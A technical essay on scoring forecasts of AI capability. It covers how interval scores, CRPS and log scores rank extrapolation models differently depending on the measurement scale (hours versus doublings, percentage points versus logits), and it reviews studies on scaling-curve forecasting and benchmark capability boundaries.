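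But the two scores use different values of α, so they multiply the size of a miss by 20 for the first forecast and by only 3.3 for the second. At the 40 percent level, the honest interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has an expected score of 0.70, which is better than the point's. At the 90 percent level, the point's expected score is 5. Nane and Cooke's example is therefore a reason to compare only intervals with the same stated probability.

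## Does the scale of measurement change the ranking?

An evaluator can score a benchmark forecast in percentage points or logits, and a forecast of the longest task an AI system can handle in hours or doublings. An interval converts exactly between scales, but its score does not, so changing only the scale can reverse the ranking of two extrapolation models.

### Hours and doublings

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a system's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose two forecasters give 90 percent intervals for a future system's horizon, which turns out to be 16 hours. Forecaster A says 4 to 12 hours and forecaster B says 8 to 100. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours counts doublings from one hour, so 16 hours is 4 doublings.

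| | Interval in hours | Score in hours | Interval in doublings | Score in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 12 | 8 + 20 × 4 = 88 | 2 to 3.585 | 1.585 + 20 × 0.415 = 9.9 |
| B | 8 to 100 | 92 | 3 to 6.64 | 3.6 |

A scores slightly better than B when errors are measured in hours, but B scores much better in doublings. B's interval extends 84 hours above the outcome, which accounts for most of its score in hours but is only 2.6 doublings.

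A logarithmic scale penalizes a high upper end lightly and a low lower end heavily. In doublings, B would still have beaten A with an upper end of 7,500 hours, whereas in hours B loses with any upper end above 96. Moving B's lower end from 8 hours to 1 adds only 7 to its score of 92 in hours, but it adds 3 to its score of 3.6 in doublings.

An honest forecaster reports the same interval whichever scale the evaluator uses, because both scores are proper and any increasing function, such as the logarithm, maps each quantile to the corresponding quantile on the new scale. For example, the horizon falls below 12 hours exactly when its logarithm falls below the logarithm of 12, so the 95 percent quantile in doublings is the logarithm of the 95 percent quantile in hours. The logarithm of the mean, however, generally differs from the mean of the logarithm. If the horizon is equally likely to be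 4 or 64 hours, its mean is 34 hours, but the mean of its logarithm is 4 doublings, which corresponds to 16 hours.

The evaluator has to convert the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) simulated taking the logarithm of the CRPS instead, and a forecaster who stated only 90 percent of the true spread got the best expected score. The conversion also must not depend on the outcome. The evaluator can divide the forecast by the last value known when the forecast was made, but dividing it by the value observed later can make the score improper.

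### Forecasts near a ceiling

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so an S-shaped curve gives narrow intervals near the top even when the forecaster has become less certain. Suppose the straight line from the seven-run example predicts a logit of 2 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁷. The 90 percent interval from the regression formula then widens from 1.15 to 1.62 logits, but shrinks from 12 percentage points (81 to 93 percent) to 3 (96 to 99 percent). This happens because a small change in the logit changes the score S by S(1 − S) times as much, a factor of 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and 0.02 at 98 percent.

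This shrinkage can reverse a ranking. When the slope dropped by 0.35 after the last run, the flexible curve had a better average interval score in logits than the straight line. Suppose the slope instead increases by 0.35, so that both forecasts are too low by as much as they were too high before. The interval scores in logits do not change. If the actual benchmark scores are 88, 95 and 98 percent, the interval scores in percentage points are as follows.

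| Target | Straight line, logits | Flexible curve, logits | Straight line, points | Flexible curve, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.15 | 1.60 | 15.7 | 23.4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.67 | 2.30 | 13.1 | 24.2 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.42 | 3.00 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Average | 3.08 | 2.30 | 15.5 | 23.3 |

The flexible curve has the better average in logits, but the straight line has the better average in percentage points. At 10²⁷ the straight line's interval misses by 0.24 logits, which is a serious miss on that scale but only half a percentage point.

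The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Three of the gains in between were almost equal in percentage points. Two intermediate scores, 31 percent (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), come from an earlier version of the problem set.

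| Step | Percentage points | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro (31% to 38%) | 7.0 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Fable 5 (83.0% to 90.2%) | 7.2 | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra (90.2% to 97.6%) | 7.4 | 1.49 |

Astra's score is only 2.4 percentage points below the maximum. Forecasting that the next system will halve Astra's error rate therefore differs by only about one point from forecasting that it will cut the rate to a tenth. A forecaster who gives a range of 97 to 100 percent for every later system will get an interval score of about 3 points each time, even if they know nothing about how fast capability is growing.

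Logits restore the differences near the ceiling, but they also magnify the noise in the test. The current Tier 4 has 43 problems. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of about 7.6 points, or 0.3 logits. At 97.6 percent the standard error is only 2.3 points, but a full logit. One more correct answer is worth 0.09 logits in the middle of the range and 0.7 logits between 41 and 42 correct. With all 43 correct, the logit is infinite. An evaluator can avoid this by adding half a problem to both the right and the wrong answers, which makes a perfect score 4.5 logits, but the choice of half a problem then determines the size of the final step.

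The true ceiling may also be below 100 percent because some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. If the highest achievable score is 95 percent, a system that scores 94 percent has a logit of 2.8 on the ordinary scale and 4.5 on a scale that ends at 95. A forecaster who does not know the ceiling therefore cannot know which logit is correct.

### What the units of open-ended scales assume

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum. It combines many benchmarks by giving each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying model, in which a system's expected score is

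score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The logit of the score is α(C − D), so the index acts as a common logit scale for all the benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These choices are arbitrary and cannot change a ranking by interval score. The S-shaped curve that relates the index to benchmark scores matters more, because it determines the spacing between systems. Stretching the upper part of the index and reshaping the curves to match would give the same predicted benchmark scores but increase the penalty for misses at high capability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that equality depends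 on the assumed curve as well as the data.

A combined index can distinguish models that score about the same on a single benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 0 percent, to the nearest percentage point, on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. On OTIS Mock AIME, an easier mathematics test, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 4 percent and Mistral Medium 3 scored 32 percent. Their scores on the combined index, ECI, are 127 and 134 respectively.

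Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new results can change the ECI of systems it has not retested. Forecasters and evaluators using the index therefore need to agree on how to link later versions to the one in the forecast.

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, but it also comes from a fitted curve. METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours, the 80 percent horizon is 4 hours when β = 1 and 1 hour when β = 0.5. If every system had the same β, changing the success rate would multiply all horizons by one factor and would not affect rankings in hours or in doublings. If β differs between systems, forecasts of the two horizons are forecasts of different things.

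In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a horizon is the amount of serial human work a system can replace with a 50 percent success rate, and that the system usually finishes much faster. Measuring capability in hours of human work therefore assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Adding ten hours to a horizon of one hour might also reflect a different gain in capability than adding ten hours to a horizon of 100.

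Ho and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizon, with an R² of 0.85. At the ECI's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, forecasters A and B would score about 49 and 18 ECI points, so B would win, as it does when the scores are in doublings.

In their own forecast for October 2028, the same uncertainty looks different on the two scales. Their 95 percent range for capability growth is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which makes a range 0.66 units wide after three years, only slightly more than one year's expected progress. Converted to a time horizon, that range runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

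An open-ended scale still depends on tests that have ceilings. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends about 3 hours (1.4 doublings) below the estimate and nearly 16 hours (2.1 doublings) above it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasts of 60 and 200 hours may differ by less than the error in measuring the outcome.

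### Evidence from forecasts scored in logarithms

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of a silver shortage or the number of deaths in an air crash. They computed the interval score from the natural logarithms of the interval's ends and of the outcome, because the outcomes ranged from fractions to numbers above 100,000 and the questions with the largest answers would have dominated an average of ordinary interval scores.

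All the models were overconfident. Coverage was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (79.1 percent), followed by Grok 4 (76.4 percent) and GPT-5.4 (75.3 percent), and lowest for DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5 percent). Coverage and the log interval score sometimes ranked the models differently. For example, GPT-5.1 (74.6 percent) had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better log interval score.

Even with logarithms, questions with large answers contributed disproportionately to the score. For outcomes between 1 and 10, most models' coverage was above 80 percent, but for outcomes above 100,000 it was mostly below 65 percent. The log scores for these large outcomes were above 10 for most models and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko report the interval score only in logarithms, so we can't tell how much the choice of scale affected their ranking. Their questions are also about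 general news, not AI capability.

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales by rescoring seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made one to four weeks ahead between March 2021 and December 2022. They calculated the weighted interval score twice, once on the original counts and once after adding 1 to each count and taking the natural logarithm.

Switching from the original scale to a logarithmic one mostly preserved the models' order for a single target. When scores were averaged over dates and places, the order changed noticeably, and the two scales agreed less at longer forecast horizons. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales. The changes came mainly from the weight each scale gives to different targets. The original scale heavily penalized forecasts that kept rising after an epidemic had peaked, while the logarithmic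 scale gave a larger penalty for missing the start of a rise, when numbers were still low. A model that tended to overshoot therefore ranked higher for case forecasts on the logarithmic scale. A simple baseline ranked lower because its intervals often included zero, which made them extremely wide in logarithms.

Capability forecasts could be affected in the same way. A benchmark score that rises from 2 to 8 percent gains 6 points, or 1.5 logits, which is about the same logit gain as Astra's over Claude Fable 5. An extrapolation model that predicts such early rises but later overshoots would score better if errors were measured in logits or logarithms than on the original scale. The epidemic results support this only by analogy, since infections can fall as well as rise and the forecasts reached only four weeks ahead.

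Bosse and colleagues also argue that logarithms suit quantities that grow exponentially. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the error in doublings is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. If the outcome is 16 hours, forecasts of 8 and 32 hours are each off by one doubling, so their errors about growth are equal. In hours, the high forecast's error is twice as large. Scoring in hours therefore favours forecasters who underestimate growth over those who overestimate it by the same amount.

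### Scores that are less sensitive to the scale

The difference between two forecasts' log scores is the same on every smooth increasing scale. Converting to a new scale g divides each forecast's probability density at the outcome y by g′(y), the slope of g there, which subtracts ln g′(y) from both log scores.

Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS offers a weaker protection. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* gives the formula

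−E|X − y| / E|X − X′| − ½ · ln E|X − X′|

with X and X′ as in the CRPS. Higher is better. Switching from hours to minutes adds the same constant to every forecast's score. Switching from hours to doublings is not a change of unit of this kind, and it can still change a ranking.

Suppose A's and B's forecasts of the 16-hour horizon are normal distributions when the horizon is measured in doublings, with the same 90 percent intervals as before. The four scores are then as follows.

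| Score | A, hours | B, hours | A, doublings | B, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score, 90% (lower is better) | 88 | 92 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 7.3 | 8.7 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Scaled CRPS (higher is better) | −3.7 | −2.5 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −5.7 | −3.7 | −3.3 | −1.3 |

The interval score and the CRPS rank the forecasts differently depending on the scale. The scaled CRPS ranks B ahead on both scales, but by different margins, and the log score ranks B ahead by 2.0 on both. Neither the scaled CRPS nor the log score can be used for a forecaster who gives only an interval.

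### Matching the scale to the decision

Changing the scale changes how much each part of the range counts. In the CRPS, moving to a scale g multiplies the squared error at each threshold x by g′(x). With natural logarithms the multiplier is 1/x, so an hour's difference near a horizon of 50 hours counts a tenth as much as one near 5 hours. The interval score's width and penalties change in the same way.

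The right weights therefore depend on the consequences of a wrong forecast. If a developer pays for human supervision by the hour, a forecast that is wrong by 40 hours costs more than one that is wrong by 4, so hours are a sensible unit. If the developer wants to know when systems will pass a given horizon, doublings are better because they translate into time. If the horizon doubles every five months, an error of one doubling moves the expected date by about five months. For a system that will carry out a task a million times, its failure rate may matter most. Raising the success rate from 98 to 99 percent prevents 10,000 failures, and so does raising it from 50 to 51 percent, so percentage points are the right unit if every failure is equally harmful. If a person has to step in after each failure and the question is how many tasks one person can oversee, a logarithm of the failure rate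 fits better, because the first improvement doubles that number and the second hardly changes it.

Bracher and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to epidemic forecasting, where they prefer the original scale because large outbreaks need the most attention. Bosse and colleagues reply that decision makers may care just as much about a rise from a low level, and they recommend asking the forecasts' users about their priorities.

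An evaluator who cares mainly about very capable systems might want to multiply each score by a weight that grows with the outcome. That makes the score improper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Weighting the thresholds inside the CRPS avoids the problem, provided the evaluator sets the weights without looking at the outcome.

One reason to report scores on more than one scale is that a published forecast usually has many users with different decisions to make. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends this in addition to using several proper scores, and *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* later added the weighted interval score of log-transformed data to its evaluation of COVID-19 projections for England. If A scores better in hours but B scores better in doublings, a reader who sees both results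 knows that B's advantage depends on tolerating a high upper end.

The researcher should name the main scale before the outcome is known, as with the stated probability of the intervals. Alternatively, the researcher can fix a weighted sum of the scores in advance, which is also proper. For forecasters A and B, adding the score in hours to w times the score in doublings puts B ahead whenever w is above 0.64. A researcher who uses the sum must therefore decide how many hours of error are as bad as one doubling.

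## What have studies that used both kinds of metric found?

No published study appears to rank compute-to-capability models by interval score. Cai et al. and Hu et al. built intervals for benchmark forecasts, but they reported how many outcomes fell inside them rather than an interval score. The closest evidence comes from studies that applied a related score to scaling curves, or the interval score to other kinds of extrapolation. In the study closest to scaling-law forecasting, point error and the uncertainty score ranked about a quarter of all pairs of methods in opposite orders.

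### Scaling curves ranked by RMSLE and log score

In that study, Lee and colleagues used 324 scaling curves from five collections. They gave each method the first part of a curve and had it forecast the rest. They measured point error by RMSLE and judged the whole forecast by the log score, which depends on the probability density at the outcome and has no term for the width of an interval.

| Collection | Curves | Quantity that grows | What the curve measures |
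|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | Training examples | Error rate |
| Translation, language modelling and BIG-Bench tasks | 20 | Training examples | Loss or task score |
| nanoGPT | 24 | Model size (embedding width) | Loss |
| ColPret | 192 | Training tokens | Loss or perplexity |
| Double descent | 16 | Model size or training examples | Error rate or loss |

None of the curves has compute on its horizontal axis. In the double-descent collection, performance improves, gets worse for a while and then improves again, which no ordinary power law can match.

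Seven of the methods gave a full predictive distribution. Five of them used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples a curve's constants from their posterior. Each of the five used a different curve, namely a power law without a floor, a power law with a floor, a shifted power law called M3, the S-shaped M4, and the broken power law. The sixth method, LC-PFN, is an older neural network built to forecast how a model improves during training.

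The seventh is Lee and colleagues' own network, NSL-PFN. They trained it on 1.6 million synthetic curves drawn from their prior to forecast directly from the visible part of a curve. It divides the range of possible outcomes into 1,000 bins and gives a probability for each.

The table lists the seven methods in order of RMSLE on the 44 language curves (the second and third collections combined). A lower RMSLE and a higher log score are better.

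| Method | RMSLE, language | Log score, language | RMSLE, ColPret | Log score, ColPret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-PFN | 0.0194 | 2.773 | 0.0271 | 2.794 |
| MCMC, M4 | 0.0235 | 2.216 | 0.0417 | 1.787 |
| MCMC, power law with floor | 0.0365 | 1.636 | 0.0533 | 1.835 |
| MCMC, M3 | 0.0368 | 1.716 | 0.0504 | 1.798 |
| LC-PFN | 0.0398 | 1.519 | 0.0289 | 2.804 |
| MCMC, power law without floor | 0.0569 | 1.732 | 0.0769 | 1.334 |
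| MCMC, broken power law | 0.0582 | 2.531 | 0.0690 | 2.727 |

On the language curves, the broken power law has the worst RMSLE of the seven methods but the second-best log score. M4's RMSLE is less than half as large, but its log score is worse. On ColPret, too, which of these two methods ranks higher depends on the metric.

NSL-PFN ranks first on both RMSLE and the log score for the language, image and double-descent curves. On ColPret it has the lowest RMSLE and practically ties with LC-PFN on the log score. Someone who only wanted the best method would therefore have chosen the same one by either metric, but the rankings often differ lower down. Across the four sets of results, the two metrics order 23 of the 84 pairs of methods differently (9 on language, 7 on ColPret, 4 on double descent and 3 on images), though some of those pairs are near ties.

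The ColPret reversal between M4 and the broken power law is also less certain than it looks in the table. Lee and colleagues ran each MCMC method three times, and M4's RMSLE on ColPret had a standard deviation of 0.030 across the runs, which is larger than the difference in RMSLE between M4 and the broken power law. The difference in log score, however, is much larger than the variation between runs.

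### Why the broken power law ranks so differently

The language reversal comes from the 24 nanoGPT curves, which make up more than half of the language set. On those curves, M4 has a lower RMSLE than the broken power law (0.0374 against 0.0887) but a worse log score (1.474 against 2.076). M4 is better by both metrics on the translation and BIG-Bench curves, and the broken power law is better by both on the language-modelling curves. Each nanoGPT curve has only seven points, including the ones to be forecast.

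How Lee and colleagues computed the point forecast may explain some of this. They used the mean of the sampled forecasts for the MCMC methods and the median for the two networks. A broken power law has many constants, and with so few data points some of the sampled curves can end up far from the others. Those curves can shift the mean a lot but hardly change the probability density near the outcome.

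The results for ordinary fitting support this explanation on the nanoGPT data. When Lee and colleagues fitted a single best curve instead of sampling, the broken power law's RMSLE was 0.0299, a third of its value under MCMC and lower than M4's 0.0360. The explanation fails on ColPret, where the single best broken power law had an even larger error (0.0998) than the MCMC version.

The broken power law's error also depends on how it is fitted. Lee and colleagues could not find out exactly how its inventors chose the number of breaks, so they tried four versions. On the double-descent curves, the RMSLE of a single fitted curve ranged from 0.0379 to 0.0987 across the versions, a larger spread than the differences between many of the methods.

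Lee and colleagues also found reversals when they changed only the curves used to train the network. On ColPret, a version trained only on M3 curves had an RMSLE of 0.035 and a log score of 1.94, while a version trained only on M4 curves had a worse RMSLE (0.075) but a better log score (2.24). On the language curves, the two versions had almost the same RMSLE (0.026 and 0.027) but very different log scores (1.57 and 2.83).

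Switching from point error to log score can reverse the ranking of two methods even when switching to interval score does not. This happens, for example, if method P misses the logarithm of the loss by 0.02 and states a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.009, while method Q misses by 0.05 and states a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Point error | 0.02 | 0.05 |
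| Log score (higher is better) | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Interval score, 90% (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 |

P does better on point error and interval score but worse on log score, because the outcome is 2.2 stated standard deviations from its forecast but only 0.005 outside its interval. The number of reversals, 23 in Lee and colleagues' study, could be higher or lower under an interval score, and their published averages are not enough to calculate it.

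### Calibration and shorter curves

Lee and colleagues also measured calibration directly. For each of several probability levels, they compared the stated probability with the share of outcomes that fell within that level, then averaged the squared differences. A lower average means better calibration.

| Method | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-PFN | 0.051 | 0.115 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
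| MCMC, M4 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.117 | 0.194 |
| MCMC, broken power law | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MCMC, power law without floor | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.135 | 0.168 |
| LC-PFN | 0.181 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.150 |

The broken power law is better calibrated than M4 on the language and ColPret curves, the two sets where it has the worse RMSLE but the better log score. This suggests that M4 has the worse log score there because it was too confident. M4 has the lowest calibration error on the image curves, but that error varied so much between runs that M4's lead over NSL-PFN means little.

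Calibration alone would give a misleading ranking on the double-descent curves. The power law without a floor has a lower calibration error there than the broken power law (0.168 against 0.207) but a much worse average log score (−10.6 against 1.3). The calibration measure counts how many outcomes fall outside each range, but not how far outside they fall.

Even the best calibration errors in the table are large. The square root of NSL-PFN's error is between 0.23 and 0.34, so its stated probabilities were typically 23 to 34 percentage points away from the observed shares. This may overstate the miscalibration if the error was calculated separately for each curve, because the targets on one curve tend to be all above or all below the forecast. But a method can evidently have the best RMSLE and log score while its intervals still have the wrong coverage.

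When Lee and colleagues hid more of each curve, NSL-PFN still had a better log score than the other Bayesian methods at every cut-off, and its lead was largest on the double-descent curves. They reported only the log score for this test, so the results cannot show whether reversals become more common when a forecaster has less data.

The synthetic training curves also limit what the test can show about distant targets. Some of these curves break, but none breaks in the hidden part when the visible part ends in a decline. Lee and colleagues deliberately left such breaks out because almost anything could follow, and the forecasts would become too uncertain to be useful. NSL-PFN therefore assumes that a falling curve will continue its trend, an assumption that failed in the seven-run example. On one double-descent curve, the network was given only the first decline, and its forecast missed the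 later rise.

### Agreement when accuracy differs widely

Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, applied the interval score given earlier to extrapolation. They used 109 problems in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. The problems covered chemical reactions, population growth, materials under stress and oscillators. Each problem had 4,000 data points for fitting and calibration and 500 test points beyond the range of those data. The targets are scientific quantities, so the results bear on AI capability only by analogy.

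Cham and colleagues made 90 percent intervals in two ways around the same point forecast. The first was ordinary conformal calibration, which gives every target an interval of the same width. For the second, they kept up to 24 formulas that fitted the data, measured how much the formulas' predictions differed at each target, and widened the interval where the predictions differed more. They set the overall scale from errors on held-out data.

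The errors and interval scores in the table are medians over the problems. The squared error is divided by the variance of the outcomes, so a value above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. The searches in the first and third rows are Cham and colleagues' own. LLM-SR is an earlier search that also uses a language model, and Ensemble-SINDy is a statistical method that builds formulas from a fixed library of terms. In the last two rows, a language model proposed only one formula.

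| Method | Squared error | Interval score, fixed width | Interval score, disagreement | Coverage, fixed width | Coverage, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback | 0.00006 | 0.0057 | 0.0028 | 62.7% | 96.4% |
| LLM-SR | 0.0022 | 0.0154 | 0.0083 | 63.5% | 92.8% |
| Search without feedback | 0.0024 | 0.0173 | 0.0192 | 67.1% | 90.6% |
| Ensemble-SINDy | 0.063 | 0.0558 | 0.0189 | 36.5% | 76.2% |
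| GPT-4o mini, one formula | 2.76 | 0.794 | – | 64.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one formula | 2.84 | 0.908 | – | 62.9% | – |

With fixed-width intervals, the six methods rank in the same order by interval score as by squared error. With intervals based on disagreement, only one pair changes order. Ensemble-SINDy scores slightly better than the search without feedback (0.0189 versus 0.0192), although its squared error is 26 times as large.

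The agreement is unsurprising because the methods differ so much in accuracy. The worst method's typical error is about 220 times the best's (the square root of the ratio of squared errors), and its fixed-width interval score is about 160 times as large. No plausible choice of interval width could offset a gap that large. Competing scaling laws differ much less in accuracy. In Bryant and Liu's comparison, the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times the winner's, and at that ratio the order can easily depend on the interval widths.

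Cham and colleagues' results also show how much the interval score depends on how the interval is built. Changing the interval improved Ensemble-SINDy's score by a factor of three without changing its point forecasts, which is why it caught up with a more accurate forecasting method. A paper that reports one interval score for a curve form is therefore testing both the curve form and one way of building an interval around it.

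Better coverage did not always improve the interval score. For the search without feedback, the disagreement method raised coverage from 67 to 91 percent, but the median interval score became slightly worse. The difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The median also understates the benefit of wider intervals, because it is barely affected by the problems with the largest penalties, where wider intervals help most.

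Cham and colleagues also tried to correct the ordinary intervals by giving more weight to calibration points that resembled the extrapolation targets. With this weighting, coverage for the search without feedback fell from 61 percent to between 36 and 44 percent on a separate set of development problems. As in the scaling-law examples, no calibration point lay beyond the fitted range. Disagreement between formulas helped because the formulas extend beyond the data. An evaluator of scaling laws could use disagreement between curve forms in the same way.

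The M4 competition, run in 2018 by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, was a much larger comparison in general forecasting. It has no connection with the M4 curve form. Teams forecast 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics, and the organisers ranked them separately by point error and by the interval score of their 95 percent intervals. They divided each interval score by the typical size of past changes in the series so that series with large values did not dominate. The same two entries came first and second in both rankings.

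That result suggests that good point forecasts and good intervals often go together when a method can learn from thousands of similar series. M4 also had many thousands of outcomes, enough to tell an overconfident method from a good one. Capability forecasters have far fewer past cases, and their targets may lie several powers of ten beyond the data.

### Scoring only the upper end

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to the subject than either of these, because they predict benchmark scores from training compute. They estimate the score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute if the later stages of training are done well. They use the 98th percentile of existing models' scores at that compute level, which they call a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimate a boundary of 83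 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods up to March 2025. They fitted each boundary on one period and tested it on the next, which was three months long in most tests. They averaged the results over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

| Boundary | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period |
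|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (ignores compute) | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Separate constant for each compute range | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve (I-spline) | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

On later models, the flexible curve's pinball loss is 0.2 percent lower than the sigmoid's, but its coverage error is higher. Zhang and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is simpler and nearly as good or better on every measure. The boundary with a separate constant for each compute range had the best coverage in the period used for fitting, but it did worse than both curves in the next period.

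The pinball loss in this study is one of the two terms in an interval score. A 96 percent interval runs from the 2 percent quantile to the 98 percent quantile, and its interval score is 50 times the sum of the pinball losses at those quantiles. The sigmoid's loss of 0.00493 would therefore contribute about 25 percentage points to the score, and the difference from the flexible curve would be only 0.05 of a point. Ignoring compute altogether would add 6.5 points. The study has no lower quantile or central forecast from which to calculate interval width or point error, so it cannot show the two kinds of metric ranking forecasts in opposite orders.

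The loss itself partly explains the near-tie. At the 98 percent quantile, a model below the boundary adds 0.02 times its distance from the boundary, so an ordinary model 20 percentage points below it adds 0.004, almost as much as the average loss. Much of the loss probably reflects the spread among models, which is the same for every boundary, so real differences between the curves look small.

A coverage error of about two points is large when only 2 percent of models should lie above the boundary. An error of 2.2 points could mean that about twice as many do, or none. The error stayed within two points on four of the six benchmarks. On MATH, too many of the later models exceeded the boundary in the earliest test. The pinball loss was also high, because it adds a large penalty for every model above a boundary that is too low. IFEval showed a weaker version of the same problem.

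Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at compute levels that both periods had in common, so they extrapolated about three months in time but not at all in compute. They found that the relationship between compute and the best scores was fairly stable over a few months for most benchmarks. They did not test whether the sigmoid or the flexible curve would do better at ten times the largest observed compute, where the two could diverge much more.

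Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries mostly stayed above the best new scores, again with MATH as the main exception. The MATH boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end, which a forecaster of larger models would extrapolate from.

### A ranking that turns over with the horizon

Changing the metric can also reverse a ranking of forecasters. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 29 language models to forecast quantities that grow and may then collapse. They compared each model's forecasting scores with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models ranged from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6) on the index, below newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra (166).

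The main test used simulated worlds from FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Each language model read a report on a game in progress and forecast values such as a civilisation's treasury, territory or number of cities at seven later dates, giving five quantiles for each. Merrill and colleagues scored the quantiles with the CRPS, which covers the whole distribution, while an interval score uses only two quantiles. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance, where a positive value means that more capable models forecast better.

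More capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (correlation +0.67) but tended to make worse ones at the longest (−0.42, 95 percent interval −0.72 to −0.02). The negative correlation came from the four quantities that often decline in the game. The correlation stayed positive for the overall score and for the number of technologies, which cannot fall.

Merrill and colleagues also scored forecasts against a single threshold, such as whether a treasury would be larger than before. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). More capable models did better on these yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45. For the four quantities that can decline, they also calculated threshold probabilities from the same five quantiles. The correlation was then +0.50 by Brier score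 and −0.51 by CRPS, so the format of the questions does not explain the difference.

Almost all of the change comes from the 90 percent quantile. The correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by pinball loss on that quantile alone, fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10 percent quantile stayed nearly flat. More capable models extrapolated the growth and so placed their 90 percent quantile far up the trend. When growth stopped, the outcome fell far below that quantile, and the pinball loss rose in proportion to the distance.

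More capable models gave wider distributions, and their upper quantiles had better coverage, so overconfidence in the usual sense is not the cause. At the longest horizon, only 61 percent of outcomes on average fell below the forecast 90th percentile, though the share was closer to 90 percent for the more capable models.

A forecaster can have better coverage but a worse loss, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 15 of 20 growing series end at 1,000 and the other five at 5,000. Forecaster A puts the 90 percent quantile at 2,000 and the chance of exceeding 3,000 at 5 percent. Forecaster B puts the quantile at 15,000 and the chance at 30 percent.

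| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes below the 90% quantile | 75% | 100% |
| Brier score at 3,000 (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average pinball loss at the 90% quantile | 750 | 1,300 |
| Same loss on natural logarithms | 0.26 | 0.23 |

B has better coverage and a better threshold score because the true share above 3,000 is 25 percent. But B's quantile is 14,000 too high in most series, and the threshold score doesn't reflect that distance.

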